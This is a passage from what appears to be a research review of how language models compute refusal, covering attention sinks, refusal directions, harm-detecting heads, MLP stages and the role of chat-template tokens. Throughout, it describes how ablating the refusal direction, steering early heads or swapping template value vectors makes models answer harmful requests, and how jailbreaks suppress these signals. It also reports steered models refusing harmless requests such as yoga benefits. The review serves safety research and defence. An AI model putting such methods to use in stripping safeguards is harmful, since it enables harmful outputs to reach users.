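In the broadcast task, inserting another sequence's sink made the model broadcast that sequence's content. The error, measured against the correct answer for the inserted content, fell from 1.91 to 0.23. Inserting an ordinary value vector changed the output by a similar amount but did not lower this error, so the sink was carrying specific content. The first layer also had a sink at the chosen token. Zeroing its value vector raised the error to 4.37, but swapping in another sequence's sink there transferred almost none of the content. A sink can therefore be necessary for a calculation without holding the information that the model finally passes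 on.

### Broadcast sinks in trained vision models

The study's pretrained models were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In DINOv2 Giant, most sinks in early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while sinks in deeper layers had ordinary value vectors and produced updates of rank close to 1.

Fesser and colleagues repeated the interventions on pretrained models and measured how much the final patch vectors changed. Zeroing the broadcast-like sinks changed them much more than zeroing the no-op-like sinks, which had little effect. But replacing a broadcast-like sink's value vector with the corresponding vector from another image had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary value vector. Most of what these sinks broadcast therefore seems to be the same for every image, although the architecture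 allows it to vary. So an ordinary-sized value vector and a rank near 1 are not enough to show that a sink carries information about the input.

They also trained four vision models to see what happens when a head has another way to do nothing. One change, gating, multiplies each component of the heads' outputs by a learned number between 0 and 1. Another added a global pathway, which computes one weighted average over all tokens and sends it back to each of them without using a sink. On the toy broadcast task, the model kept using its sink even with this pathway. It switched to the pathway only when training also penalised attention for adding the same vector to every token.

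| Model | No-op-like sinks per image | Broadcast-like sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gating | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gating, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

Gating removed the no-op-like sinks but increased the broadcast-like ones about fortyfold. Fesser and colleagues interpret this as the model moving shared computation into broadcast sinks once it no longer needs sinks for no-ops. The combined design brought the number of broadcast-like sinks down again and also did best on two tests of labelling image regions. The global pathway without gating had the fewest broadcast-like sinks but the lowest accuracy, so fewer sinks did not mean a better model. In another DINOv2 model, registers (extra learned tokens added to the sequence) took over most of the sinks'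 attention, but some of them acted as no-op sinks and others as broadcast sinks.

The fall in no-op-like sinks is weaker evidence than the rise in broadcast-like ones. The table counts a head if at least 90% of positions give half or more of their attention to the same token. When Fesser and colleagues required this of every position, the baseline had at most 0.02 no-op-like sinks per image, so gating had almost nothing to remove. The rise in broadcast-like sinks remained under the stricter rule. Each design had only one trained model, and the two models with the global pathway also started from different settings.

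The classification is also uncertain because the study counted a sink as broadcast-like if its value vector was at least half the usual length, and gating acts after that point. A gated head could attend to a token with a long value vector and then suppress the result. The study ran its causal tests on toy and pretrained models, not on these gated ones, so some of the 3.80 may be no-ops in which the gate shuts off the output.

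Applying these results to language models requires care because the vision transformers had no causal mask. Every token could attend to the whole image, so a sink at any position could gather information from all of it. In a chat model, a sink can gather information from the whole request only if it comes after the request. BOS attends only to itself, so it can at most broadcast a constant. The two measurements still apply, since neither depends on the mask. But the baseline vision model had less than one sink per image across 368 heads, while nearly half the heads in Llama 3.1 8B have a strong first-token sink. Gating could have a quite different effect where sinks are so much more common.

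### First-token sinks as suppressors

A constant contribution can still affect what a model does. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found that the first token's value vector in Llama 3.1 8B points slightly against those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' vectors have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Small amounts of attention to many ordinary tokens therefore add up in a shared direction, and the sink cancels part of the total.

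They approximate the length of a head's output as

‖headᵢ‖ ≈ √(α²a² + 2α(1 − α)g + (1 − α)²b²),

where α is the attention to the sink, a is the length of its value vector, b is the typical length of the others, and g is the average dot product between them. If a = 1, b = 2 and the cosine is −0.2, then g = −0.4. The output has length 1 when the sink receives all the attention, but only 0.81 when it receives 76%. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same pattern in Llama, where the smallest outputs occurred well below full attention to the sink. Opposition is only part of the reason, because with g = 0 the formula still gives a minimum of 0.89 at 80% attention.

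To test whether the model relies on this vector, they scaled it down in layers 2 to 30 and measured perplexity on 128 educational web texts. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank towards zero, which suggests that the vector is not merely an imperfect zero. The reliance is probably learned rather than unavoidable, since Gu and colleagues' small models did just as well when trained with a sink whose value vector was exactly zero.

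Yoo and colleagues likewise describe the sink's value vector as a shared bias added to the output at every position. They also removed single heads from their multimodal model. Two of these heads each gave the sink about 76–78% of their attention, but removing one raised the score on a test of audiovisual hallucination by 1.36%, while removing the other lowered it by 3.91%.

An experiment on BOS could change whether a model refuses a request even if BOS held no information about that request. Shrinking the BOS value vector would remove a constant that later calculations depend on, which might disrupt refusal along with many other behaviors.

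### Secondary sinks

Sinks that form later in the text are more relevant to anything that depends on the prompt. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, looked for them by feeding written solutions to mathematics problems into models from 11 families. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen, certain tokens behaved normally until layer 22, where the MLP turned their vectors almost exactly towards the BOS vector and made them much longer. One solution had such sinks at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530.

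Secondary sinks are usually tokens with little meaning, such as spaces, line breaks and single digits. They draw less attention than BOS and last for 2 to 22 layers. They tend to appear in the middle layers, where attention to BOS is lowest, so they may compensate for the weaker BOS sink. Across 30 solutions, Wong and colleagues found 33,727 secondary sinks in Qwen3 32B, 75 in the DeepSeek model and none in Llama 3.1 8B.

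The layers before the conversion help determine which tokens become sinks. In the DeepSeek model, future sinks were already distinguishable from other weak tokens by layer 19, and replacing their activations in earlier layers with those of an average token often stopped the sink from forming. Those earlier layers can attend to the preceding text, so the request can affect both where a secondary sink forms and its vector before conversion, whereas it can affect neither for BOS.

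After conversion, however, a secondary sink resembles BOS in its direction and short value vector, so it probably passes on little. A sink after the request can therefore carry information about harm, but does not necessarily do so. The layer where conversion happens could matter for the template tokens before the reply, where researchers have looked for the refusal decision. If one of these tokens became a secondary sink, heads in layers before the conversion could still read its information about the request, while heads in later layers might receive little more than a copy of BOS. Wong and colleagues studied only mathematical text, so whether this happens with harmful requests is unknown.

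## How a harmful request becomes a refusal

Most attempts to trace refusal through a network work backwards from the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues computed it as a difference of means,

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless),

taking both means at the same layer and the same template token after the request. If two harmful prompts give the vectors (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two harmless prompts give (1, 2) and (1, 0), the means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so r = (3, 1). Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to each prompt, such as its topic. It does not cancel accidental differences between the two sets, so r could turn out to have nothing to do with refusal.

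They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts, which gave one candidate direction for every combination of layer and template token. On separate prompts, they checked whether ablating a candidate stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and whether adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They kept the candidate that did best on both tests while changing little else about the model's behaviour.

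A single direction, r, passed both tests in all 13 open chat models studied, which ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but largely stopped refusing when r was ablated. Adding r made them refuse ordinary requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

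Ablating r had little effect on most other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU and GSM8K moved by at most 1.5 points, although scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. But r does not account for all refusal. The modified Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of a set of harmful requests without its default safety instructions in the prompt, but to only 22.6% with them. Arditi and colleagues also leave open whether r represents refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger".

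### One direction or several

Models decline requests for many reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests too incomplete to answer, requests that assume the model has a human body, and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. Taking the difference of means for each set gave 11 directions in each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and these directions were clearly different. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

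Steering along any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect: the model refused harmful and harmless prompts alike, though its wording changed. The direction from requests that presuppose a body made the model stress that it was not human, while the one from incomplete requests made it say tersely that it was confused. At the steering strengths used for the main results, most directions made the models refuse over 90% of all requests, which would hide most differences between the directions. Joad and colleagues report that the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones held at lower strengths, though some of the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually.

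Ablation distinguished the directions more clearly. For each direction, the table shows the share of refusals that disappeared when only that direction was ablated. Every direction was tested on the same prompts, all of which the unmodified model had refused.

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective of the 11 | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
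| One computed from a mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction presumably captures something that the 11 kinds of refusal share and that each set captures poorly on its own. The exact sizes of the effects are doubtful, because ablating the general safety direction removed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma by this count, yet Joad and colleagues also write that it made safety refusals collapse.

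Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which express a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, to look for what the 11 refusal directions share. A small core of features was active across the refusal categories, and many others appeared in only one or a few. The 11 directions therefore seem to be different mixtures of overlapping features, which would explain why steering along any of them causes refusal. Joad and colleagues also describe two earlier findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions that together form a cone, and Prakash and colleagues found "hydra" features that stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed.

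Refusal is also redundant across layers. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) removed one refusal direction per model from the outputs of selected components (whole attention layers or MLPs). In four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters, removing it from 28–48% of the components below the layer where they measured the direction reproduced 88–101% of the full effect. They then removed the direction only from the components they had left out. This rarely produced harmful replies in Gemma 2 2B (1.6%) and Phi-4 Mini (3.3%), but did so more often in Mistral Small (17.8%) and Qwen3 4B (34.6%). In the latter two models, the left-out components therefore carry part of the same signal.

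### Which heads read the harmful words

Only attention can move information between positions, so some heads must pick up the evidence of harm. In Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model Arditi and colleagues studied, the eight heads that wrote most strongly along r normally attended to the request. This does not show whether they responded to the harmful words in particular.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, addressed this with pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. They scored each head by

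D = average of (attention to the changed word in the harmful prompt − attention to the changed word in the neutral prompt),

measuring attention from the last token of the prompt. If a head gives 0.30 of its attention to "bomb" and 0.05 to "model", that pair contributes 0.25. The heads with the highest scores, which they call harmful detection heads, were mostly in the early and middle layers of the six models they studied.

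They also identified refusal heads, whose outputs point along a refusal direction during the reply, and safety neurons, which are single MLP units that do the same. To test whether the detection heads drive the refusal heads, they swapped the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts of a pair and kept everything else fixed. Refusal-head activity normally differs between harmful and neutral prompts, and the table shows how much of that difference each swap accounted for.

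| Model | Neutral output put into the harmful prompt | Harmful output put into the neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

In every model, adding the evidence of harm had a larger effect than removing it. This would happen if several groups of heads detect the evidence and any of them can raise the refusal signal, because removing one group leaves the others in place. In Llama 3 8B, the detection heads had little effect by this measure, and Chu and colleagues suggest that this model's pathway is more diffuse or partly bypasses them. Zeroing safety neurons weakened the refusal heads even more than zeroing detection heads did, so MLPs are involved before the refusal heads act.

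*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in a study of both harmful requests and topics politically censored in China. In Qwen3 8B, a "gate" head in layer 17 attends to the politically sensitive word, and "amplifier" heads in later layers strengthen the refusal signal. Zeroing the gate head reduced the direct contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested.

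The gate head's effect was small. Frank measured how much less likely the model was to answer normally after a sensitive prompt than after a matched control. Replacing the gate head's output with its output from the control closed only 1.1% of that gap. In Phi-4 Mini, zeroing the corresponding head left refusals at 30 out of 30, while intervening on 26 heads reduced them to 18. A head can therefore be upstream of other refusal heads without being necessary for refusal.

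The amplifier heads in Qwen3 8B attended mainly to formatting and position tokens. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model that can write out its reasoning before answering. With reasoning switched off, the template leaves an empty span between two markers, and certain heads attended to that span when the model received a harmful request. Removing those heads lowered the refusal rate more than removing random ones. Because the span comes after the request, it can hold information about it. This is consistent with a relay in which some heads process the harmful words and others retrieve the result from a template token.

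*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small fraction of attention heads in reasoning models strongly suppress the refusal signal at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. The refusal signal at the start of a reply is thus the net effect of heads that strengthen it and heads that weaken it.

### Heads that attacks suppress

This balance fails under a jailbreak, a prompt that rewrites or surrounds a harmful request so that the model answers it. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, June 2026) compared how heads respond to harmless prompts, plain harmful requests and jailbreak versions of the same requests. The researchers needed pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they obtained 176 such pairs for Llama 3 8B and 378 for Llama 2 7B.

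They started with a refusal direction from a middle layer and worked out how much each earlier head could contribute to it. If a matrix W turns a vector x into Wx, then

r · (Wx) = (Wᵀr) · x,

so Wᵀr is the direction that x must have for the result to point along r. Repeating this step through the output and value matrices of each layer gives every head its own target direction. A head's score is the dot product of its output at the end of the request with that target. The calculation leaves out the MLPs and layer normalisation.

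Yin and colleagues then compared each head's scores across the three kinds of prompt. They counted two sets of scores as different if their distributions overlapped by less than half. Among the heads that separated harmful from harmless requests, most responded the same way under attack, while some responded less and others more.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads analysed | 416 | 480 |
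| Respond to harm, similar under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Respond to harm, weaker under attack | 21 | 20 |
| Respond to harm, stronger under attack | 17 | 19 |
| Harmful replies after pushing 8 of the weaker group away from refusal | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| Harmful replies after pushing all of the weaker group | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| Harmful replies after pushing as many random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

Attacks weakened heads mostly in the first four layers and strengthened heads mostly in the middle layers. The last three rows of the table come from plain harmful requests, to which the unmodified models almost never gave a harmful reply. A few early heads can therefore decide whether a model refuses. However, the intervention pushed these heads' outputs away from refusal instead of removing them, so it does not show how much refusal depends on what the heads normally add. Yin and colleagues do not claim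 that real jailbreaks work only in this way.

The opposite test targeted the heads that respond more strongly under attack. Suppressing them during jailbreaks lowered the average strength of the refusal signal in later layers by 14% in Llama 3 8B and 18% in Llama 2 7B. These heads contribute to the refusal signal that remains during a jailbreak, but most of it must come from elsewhere.

A head's score is a sum over tokens, so Yin and colleagues could separate the contribution of the harmful words from that of the text the attack added. The harmful words contributed about equally to the scores of the weakened and strengthened heads. The added text lowered the scores of the weakened heads by a median of about 1.5 standard deviations and raised those of the strengthened heads by about the same amount, measured against harmless prompts. Lost attention alone would not produce this pattern, because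 a head that only shifted its attention from the harmful words to neutral text would move back towards its score on harmless prompts, whereas the attack text pushed the weakened heads below that score.

Much of the signal survives, so a detector can read it even when the model complies. Yin and colleagues built a detector that needs no training and tested it on ten sets of harmful and harmless prompts. For Qwen 7B, its average F1 score was 0.86, compared with 0.51 for treating the model's refusals as detections. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. The model often represents a request as harmful and answers it anyway, so something after recognition must determine whether it refuses.

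### From recognised harm to the words of a refusal

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (October 2026), Weng, He and colleagues located this later step mainly in the MLPs. They compared 18 pairs of models, each a base model and its chat version, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models had 1 to 27 billion parameters.

Recognition was measured with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell harmful from harmless prompts using only what one component adds to the residual stream. Averaged over layers, probes trained on attention outputs did better than probes trained on MLP outputs in all 36 models, and the gap was largest in the early layers. Adding the attention output also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the residual stream, while adding the MLP output made almost no difference.

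For refusal, they treated the vector h at an intermediate layer as though it were the final one, converted it into a score z for every word in the vocabulary, and computed

R(h) = log Σ exp(z of refusal words) − log Σ exp(z of compliance words).

A component's refusal writing is the change in R when the model adds that component's output. Suppose an MLP raises R from 2 to 4 on harmful prompts and from −2 to −1.5 on harmless ones. Its refusal writing is 2 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless ones, and its harm-selective writing is the difference, 1.5.

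In every chat model, MLPs did more harm-selective writing than attention, summed over layers. The MLP total was higher in the chat model than in its base model in all 18 pairs, while the attention total was higher in only 12. The last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23% of positive MLP writing in base models and 64% in chat models. The probes did not improve systematically from base to chat models, so training seems to have mainly changed how the models use evidence of harm that they could already represent.

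Weng and colleagues tested whether the two steps are connected by copying attention outputs from a harmful prompt into the run on a matched harmless prompt, at selected layers and the position just before the reply. They then repeated this while holding selected later MLPs at their original outputs for the harmless prompt. If the later MLPs turn the copied signal into refusal, holding them fixed should cancel much of the effect. The table shows the results with written reasoning switched off.

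| Model | Refusals per 100 harmless prompts: unmodified | With copied attention | With copied attention and fixed MLPs | Share of the shift in R cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 | 64% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 | 65% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 | 19% |

The result is clearest in Gemma 4 12B. Copying in attention outputs from harmful prompts quadrupled its refusals, and holding the later MLPs fixed brought refusals almost back to normal. Copying in attention outputs from harmless prompts raised the number of harmful requests it answered from 4 to 22, and holding the MLPs fixed reduced this to 5. The pathway was weak or absent in Qwen3.5 9B, and with reasoning switched on, the copied outputs hardly changed any model's replies.

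On separate prompts, fixing the chosen later MLPs cancelled 26–83% of the shift in three models. Fixing attention at the same layers cancelled at most 19% and made the shift larger in two models, so MLPs matter more than attention at that stage. But fixing a random selection of later MLPs also cancelled 30–84% of the shift, and in Gemma this worked almost as well as fixing the chosen ones. The conversion into refusal therefore seems to be spread over many MLPs.

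These findings seem to conflict with Siu and colleagues' finding that attention layers make the largest single contributions to the refusal direction, while MLPs add smaller amounts across many layers. The results differ partly because Siu and colleagues measured a direction in the middle of the network, whereas Weng and colleagues measured support for particular words at the output. Weng and colleagues also added positive and negative contributions together. In their chat models, attention's negative contributions were typically 1.2 times its positive ones, so some attention layers could push strongly towards refusal even though attention as a whole did not.

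*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) supports the view that the middle and the end of the network play different roles in refusal. In a multilingual model, harm was detectable in the middle layers, but the change that accompanied refusal was almost perpendicular to the direction that marked harm. That change grew in size from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 raised the probability of refusal words, but the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output.

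The findings of Weng and colleagues still conflict with Frank's estimate that MLPs supply only about 23% of the direct push towards refusal at the output of Qwen3 8B, which both studies tested. The studies used different prompts, since Frank's main set concerned political censorship, and different methods. Frank projected each component's output onto a fixed direction, whereas Weng and colleagues recalculated the word scores after every step. Their method also applies the final layer's conversion into words at every earlier layer, which probably favours late components because their outputs are already close to the form that this conversion takes as input.

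Experiments that changed models' replies are stronger evidence for a pathway from attention to MLPs than any estimate of how much each contributes. But those experiments began with attention in the middle layers and at the end of the prompt, so they do not trace the whole route from the harmful word to the refusal.

### Do refusal heads rest on the first token?

Refusal resembles the task in Ran-Milo's theorem, where a model must respond to a trigger and otherwise add nothing. This suggests that heads that write refusal should attend to the first token when a prompt is harmless and to the request when it is harmful. No published study appears to measure this directly.

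Some existing results fit the prediction. Siu and colleagues found that on harmless prompts, attention layers tend to write nothing along the refusal direction or to write against it. But a head could do this without resting on the first token. Suppose the first token's value vector is zero, and the value vectors at a harmful and a harmless word have projections of 4 and 0 on r. The head then writes nothing along r whether it attends to the first token or to the harmless word.

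| Type of head | Prompt | Weight on first token | Weight on request | Output along r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches its attention | Harmful | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| Switches its attention | Harmless | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Always reads the request | Harmful | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| Always reads the request | Harmless | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

The two heads write exactly the same amount of refusal, but only the first is dormant on harmless prompts. The second may be copying other information from the request.

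Frank's gate head comes closest to the switching pattern. It attends to the sensitive word in prompts that contain one, and to generic punctuation in matched prompts that don't. Punctuation can act as a sink, as full stops do in Llama 2 7B, but the head is inactive on the matched prompts only if the punctuation marks have short value vectors. Chu and colleagues' detection heads also switch their attention, because the score D selects heads that do. But D measures attention only to the changed word, so it doesn't show where the attention goes in a neutral prompt.

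*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares each head's average attention to the sink when a harmful prompt is paired with a harmful answer and when it is paired with a refusal. About half the heads attended more to the sink with harmful answers, and the rest attended more with refusals. Because every prompt was harmful, the comparison cannot show whether any head attends mainly to the sink when the prompt is harmless. The paper also describes the two groups inconsistently, stating both that switching off the first group reduces harmful replies and that it increases them.

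Other results count against a simple version of the prediction. Frank's amplifier heads and the heads in *When Thinking Backfires* attend to tokens without meaning even when the prompt is sensitive or harmful, and some of those heads help produce the refusal. For heads like these, only the value vectors would distinguish an inactive head from an active one.

Existing tools can test this prediction directly. An experimenter would select the heads that write most strongly along r on one set of harmful prompts, then examine them on new pairs of prompts, one harmless and one harmful, that differ in one word. At the last template token, they would record each head's attention to the first token, the length of its output and the output's projection on r. If the prediction is right, the harmless prompt should give high attention to the first token and an output close to zero. The harmful prompt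 should move attention to the request, or to a template token that holds information about it, and increase both the length of the output and its projection on r.

The choice of position matters because a head could be active at the last template token and dormant everywhere else, and an average over the whole prompt would hide the change. The test also needs comparison heads from the same layers with similar average attention to the first token, since most heads have a sink regardless of their function. It should treat a head as dormant when it attends to any token with a short value vector, including full stops and line breaks. Finally, setting the selected heads to zero should weaken refusal of harmful prompts but hardly affect replies to harmless ones.

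Even a clear positive result would cover only part of the pathway. An MLP has no weights that must sum to 1, so it can add almost nothing without needing a sink. The late MLPs that Weng and colleagues studied could therefore contribute little on harmless prompts, regardless of what the attention heads do.

The result would still help predict how filler affects refusal. A head that switches to harmful words must score them far above the first token, so neutral filler should only slightly dilute its attention to them. A head that attends to any request the same way would probably score filler in the user's message about as highly as the request itself, so its contribution to refusal would shrink as the message grew longer.

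## Where in the prompt refusal is decided

Attention heads that help produce a refusal read from several positions, including tokens with no meaning of their own. Researchers have focused on two positions, the last token of the request and the last template token before the reply. In the phishing example, these are "email" and the marker that opens the model's reply. Both positions can attend to the whole request, and the template tokens add no information about it, so any difference in what the two positions hold about the request must come from further processing of the same text.

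Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the two positions because they observed that Llama 2 may stop refusing a prompt if the template marker that follows the user's request is missing.

### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the template

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so simply comparing the two cannot separate harm from refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At each position, they checked whether the vectors for these exceptions were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for answered harmless ones.

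| Request | Model's response | Closer group at last request token | Closer group at last template token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Answers | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless | Refuses | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Across many prompts, the vectors at the last request token tend to group by whether the request is harmful, and those at the last template token by whether the model is about to refuse or answer, with some overlap between groups. Jailbreak prompts generally moved the vector at the last template token towards the answered group, but only some kinds left the vector at the last request token clearly on the harmful side.

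A difference of means at the last request token gives a harmfulness direction, and the same calculation at the last template token gives the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine between them is about 0.1. This low similarity is weak evidence that they represent separate concepts, because both calculations can use the same harmful and harmless prompts and differ only in token position. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so steering does not distinguish them.

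Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. The prompt stated a user's request and asked whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not, so a word that normally signals agreement now meant that the request was harmful. The table shows the typical answers.

| User wants to make | Unmodified answer | After steering along harmfulness | After adding refusal |
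|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction made the model answer "No", which in this test means that making a bomb is harmless. The direction evidently makes words of refusal more likely, whatever they mean in context. But answering "No" is different from declining to answer, so the test also shows that the direction's effect depends on the prompt.

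Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found the same separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families, but only at some depths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for the two concepts are most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27 of 32. They also computed both directions from the first 32 tokens of replies. At layer 27, each reply direction was aligned with the prompt direction for the same concept and nearly perpendicular to the direction for the other. This makes it unlikely that the two directions differ only because researchers read them at different token positions.

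Three kinds of successful jailbreak had different effects on these directions. Asking the model to play a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, while disguising the request as code suppressed both. Rewording the request suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model answered anyway. This last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal direction at the last template token determines whether the model refuses. With the persona and rewording attacks, both signals returned strongly once the model was writing its harmful reply, apparently too late to stop it.

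These findings suggest two practical uses. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to detect jailbreaks. On prompts that used persuasion against Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that harmful prompts activate both directions together, which cut the average success rate of attacks by a factor of about 4.7 in each of two models.

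### Safety anchored in the template

If refusal is computed at the template tokens, the final position might depend more on them than on the request. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) call this dependence template-anchored safety alignment. They tested for it in six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens.

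They began with attention from the last position of the prompt. For each head and each region R, either the request or the template tokens after it, they computed

δ(R) = average attention to R in harmful prompts − average attention to R in harmless prompts.

If a head places 0.55 of its attention on the template in harmful prompts and 0.30 in harmless ones, its δ for the template is 0.25. Across heads, δ had a long positive tail for the template and a long negative tail for the request, so a minority of heads shift strongly from the request to the template when the request is harmful. For example, head 21 in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless request, but to the role word "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

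To find out whether the model uses what these heads retrieve, Leong and colleagues replaced value vectors in a harmful prompt with those from its harmless partner, in one region at a time. They measured how far the final vector at the last position moved along a direction that separates compliance from refusal. Let m be the projection on that direction. The effect of a replacement, as a share of the full difference, is

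(m after replacement − m harmful) / (m harmless − m harmful).

If m is 6 for the harmless prompt, −4 for the harmful prompt and 3.5 after the replacement, the replacement closes 7.5 of the 10-point gap, an effect of 75%. Replacing the template's value vectors in a few important heads had a large effect, while replacing the request's had little. In most models, the request's effect remained much smaller than the template's even when the replacement covered many more heads.

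The request still matters, because the template tokens must have obtained their signal from it. When the researchers replaced the request's value vectors, they left the template's value vectors as they were in the harmful prompt, which preserved the evidence that had already reached the template. The experiment compares two routes into the last position and shows that most of the signal arrives through the template.

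The replacements also changed what the models wrote. When Leong and colleagues kept the template's value vectors at their harmless values throughout a reply, without changing the request, models complied with harmful requests about as often as under three established jailbreak methods, and sometimes more often. In Llama 3 8B, they tracked the harmfulness signal through the template during real attacks. The signal began low and rose sharply in the middle layers when attacks failed, reaching about the level of a plain harmful request, but rose only modestly when they succeeded.

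Their remedy monitors the reply as well as the template. A probe built from the template tokens in a middle layer could still recognise harmful text across the first 50 tokens of a reply. Leong and colleagues applied such a probe at every position i of the reply and steered towards refusal whenever it found harm:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + α d if xᵢ · d > λ,

where d is the harmfulness direction from the template, α the strength of the correction and λ the threshold. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

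| Attack | Gemma 2 9B, before and after | Llama 3 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written jailbreak prompt | 89.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Automatically generated suffix | 62.3% → 5.7% | 29.6% → 3.1% |
| Repeated rewording by another model | 94.3% → 11.9% | 56.6% → 16.2% |

This adds a second check during the reply, but the model's own first decision still depends on the template, so Leong and colleagues are not quite exact when they describe it as detaching safety from the template.

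Template tokens also carry information about harmfulness in the middle of a reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) made models continue from a harmful opening, and refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after only 25 tokens. They then took the template tokens that normally open a reply and inserted them into the harmful text. Simple classifiers at the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy, far better than classifiers at the last ordinary token. The role word "assistant" usually worked best and a line break much less well, so which token is used matters as well as its position.

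The models could also act on this information. When Zhang and colleagues let well-aligned models continue from the inserted markers, most refused more than 95% of the time, even deep into a harmful reply. Training apparently taught models to assess the conversation wherever a reply seems to begin. The harmful text adds evidence, which may be why the separation improved as the reply grew longer.

### Removing parts of the template

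Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) removed the template's different kinds of token separately in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, a study of distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate the word probabilities of a larger teacher. For students, they used chat models with 2 to 3 billion parameters that already refused most harmful requests, and trained them further on about 15,000 harmless instructions, either with the chat template or as plain text.

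Distillation with the template weakened refusal more than distillation without it. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should refuse, the share that Gemma 2 2B fulfilled rose from 16.0% to 51.4% after training with the template, but only to 19.2% after training without it. Training with the template also changed the refusal direction more. The new direction's cosine similarity with the original was between 0.53 and 0.75, compared with at least 0.97 after training without the template.

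Budathoki and colleagues suggest that harmless training examples in the chat format overwrite associations between template tokens and refusal. That explanation is incomplete, because most of the damage occurred only when both teacher and student used the template. When only the student used it, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose to just 18.3%.

They then removed parts of the template at test time. The table shows the share of harmful replies on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, for the original students and for those distilled with the chat template.

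| Model | Full template | Without BOS and end-of-turn tokens | Without role tags | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, distilled | 39.8% | 25.8% | 24.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
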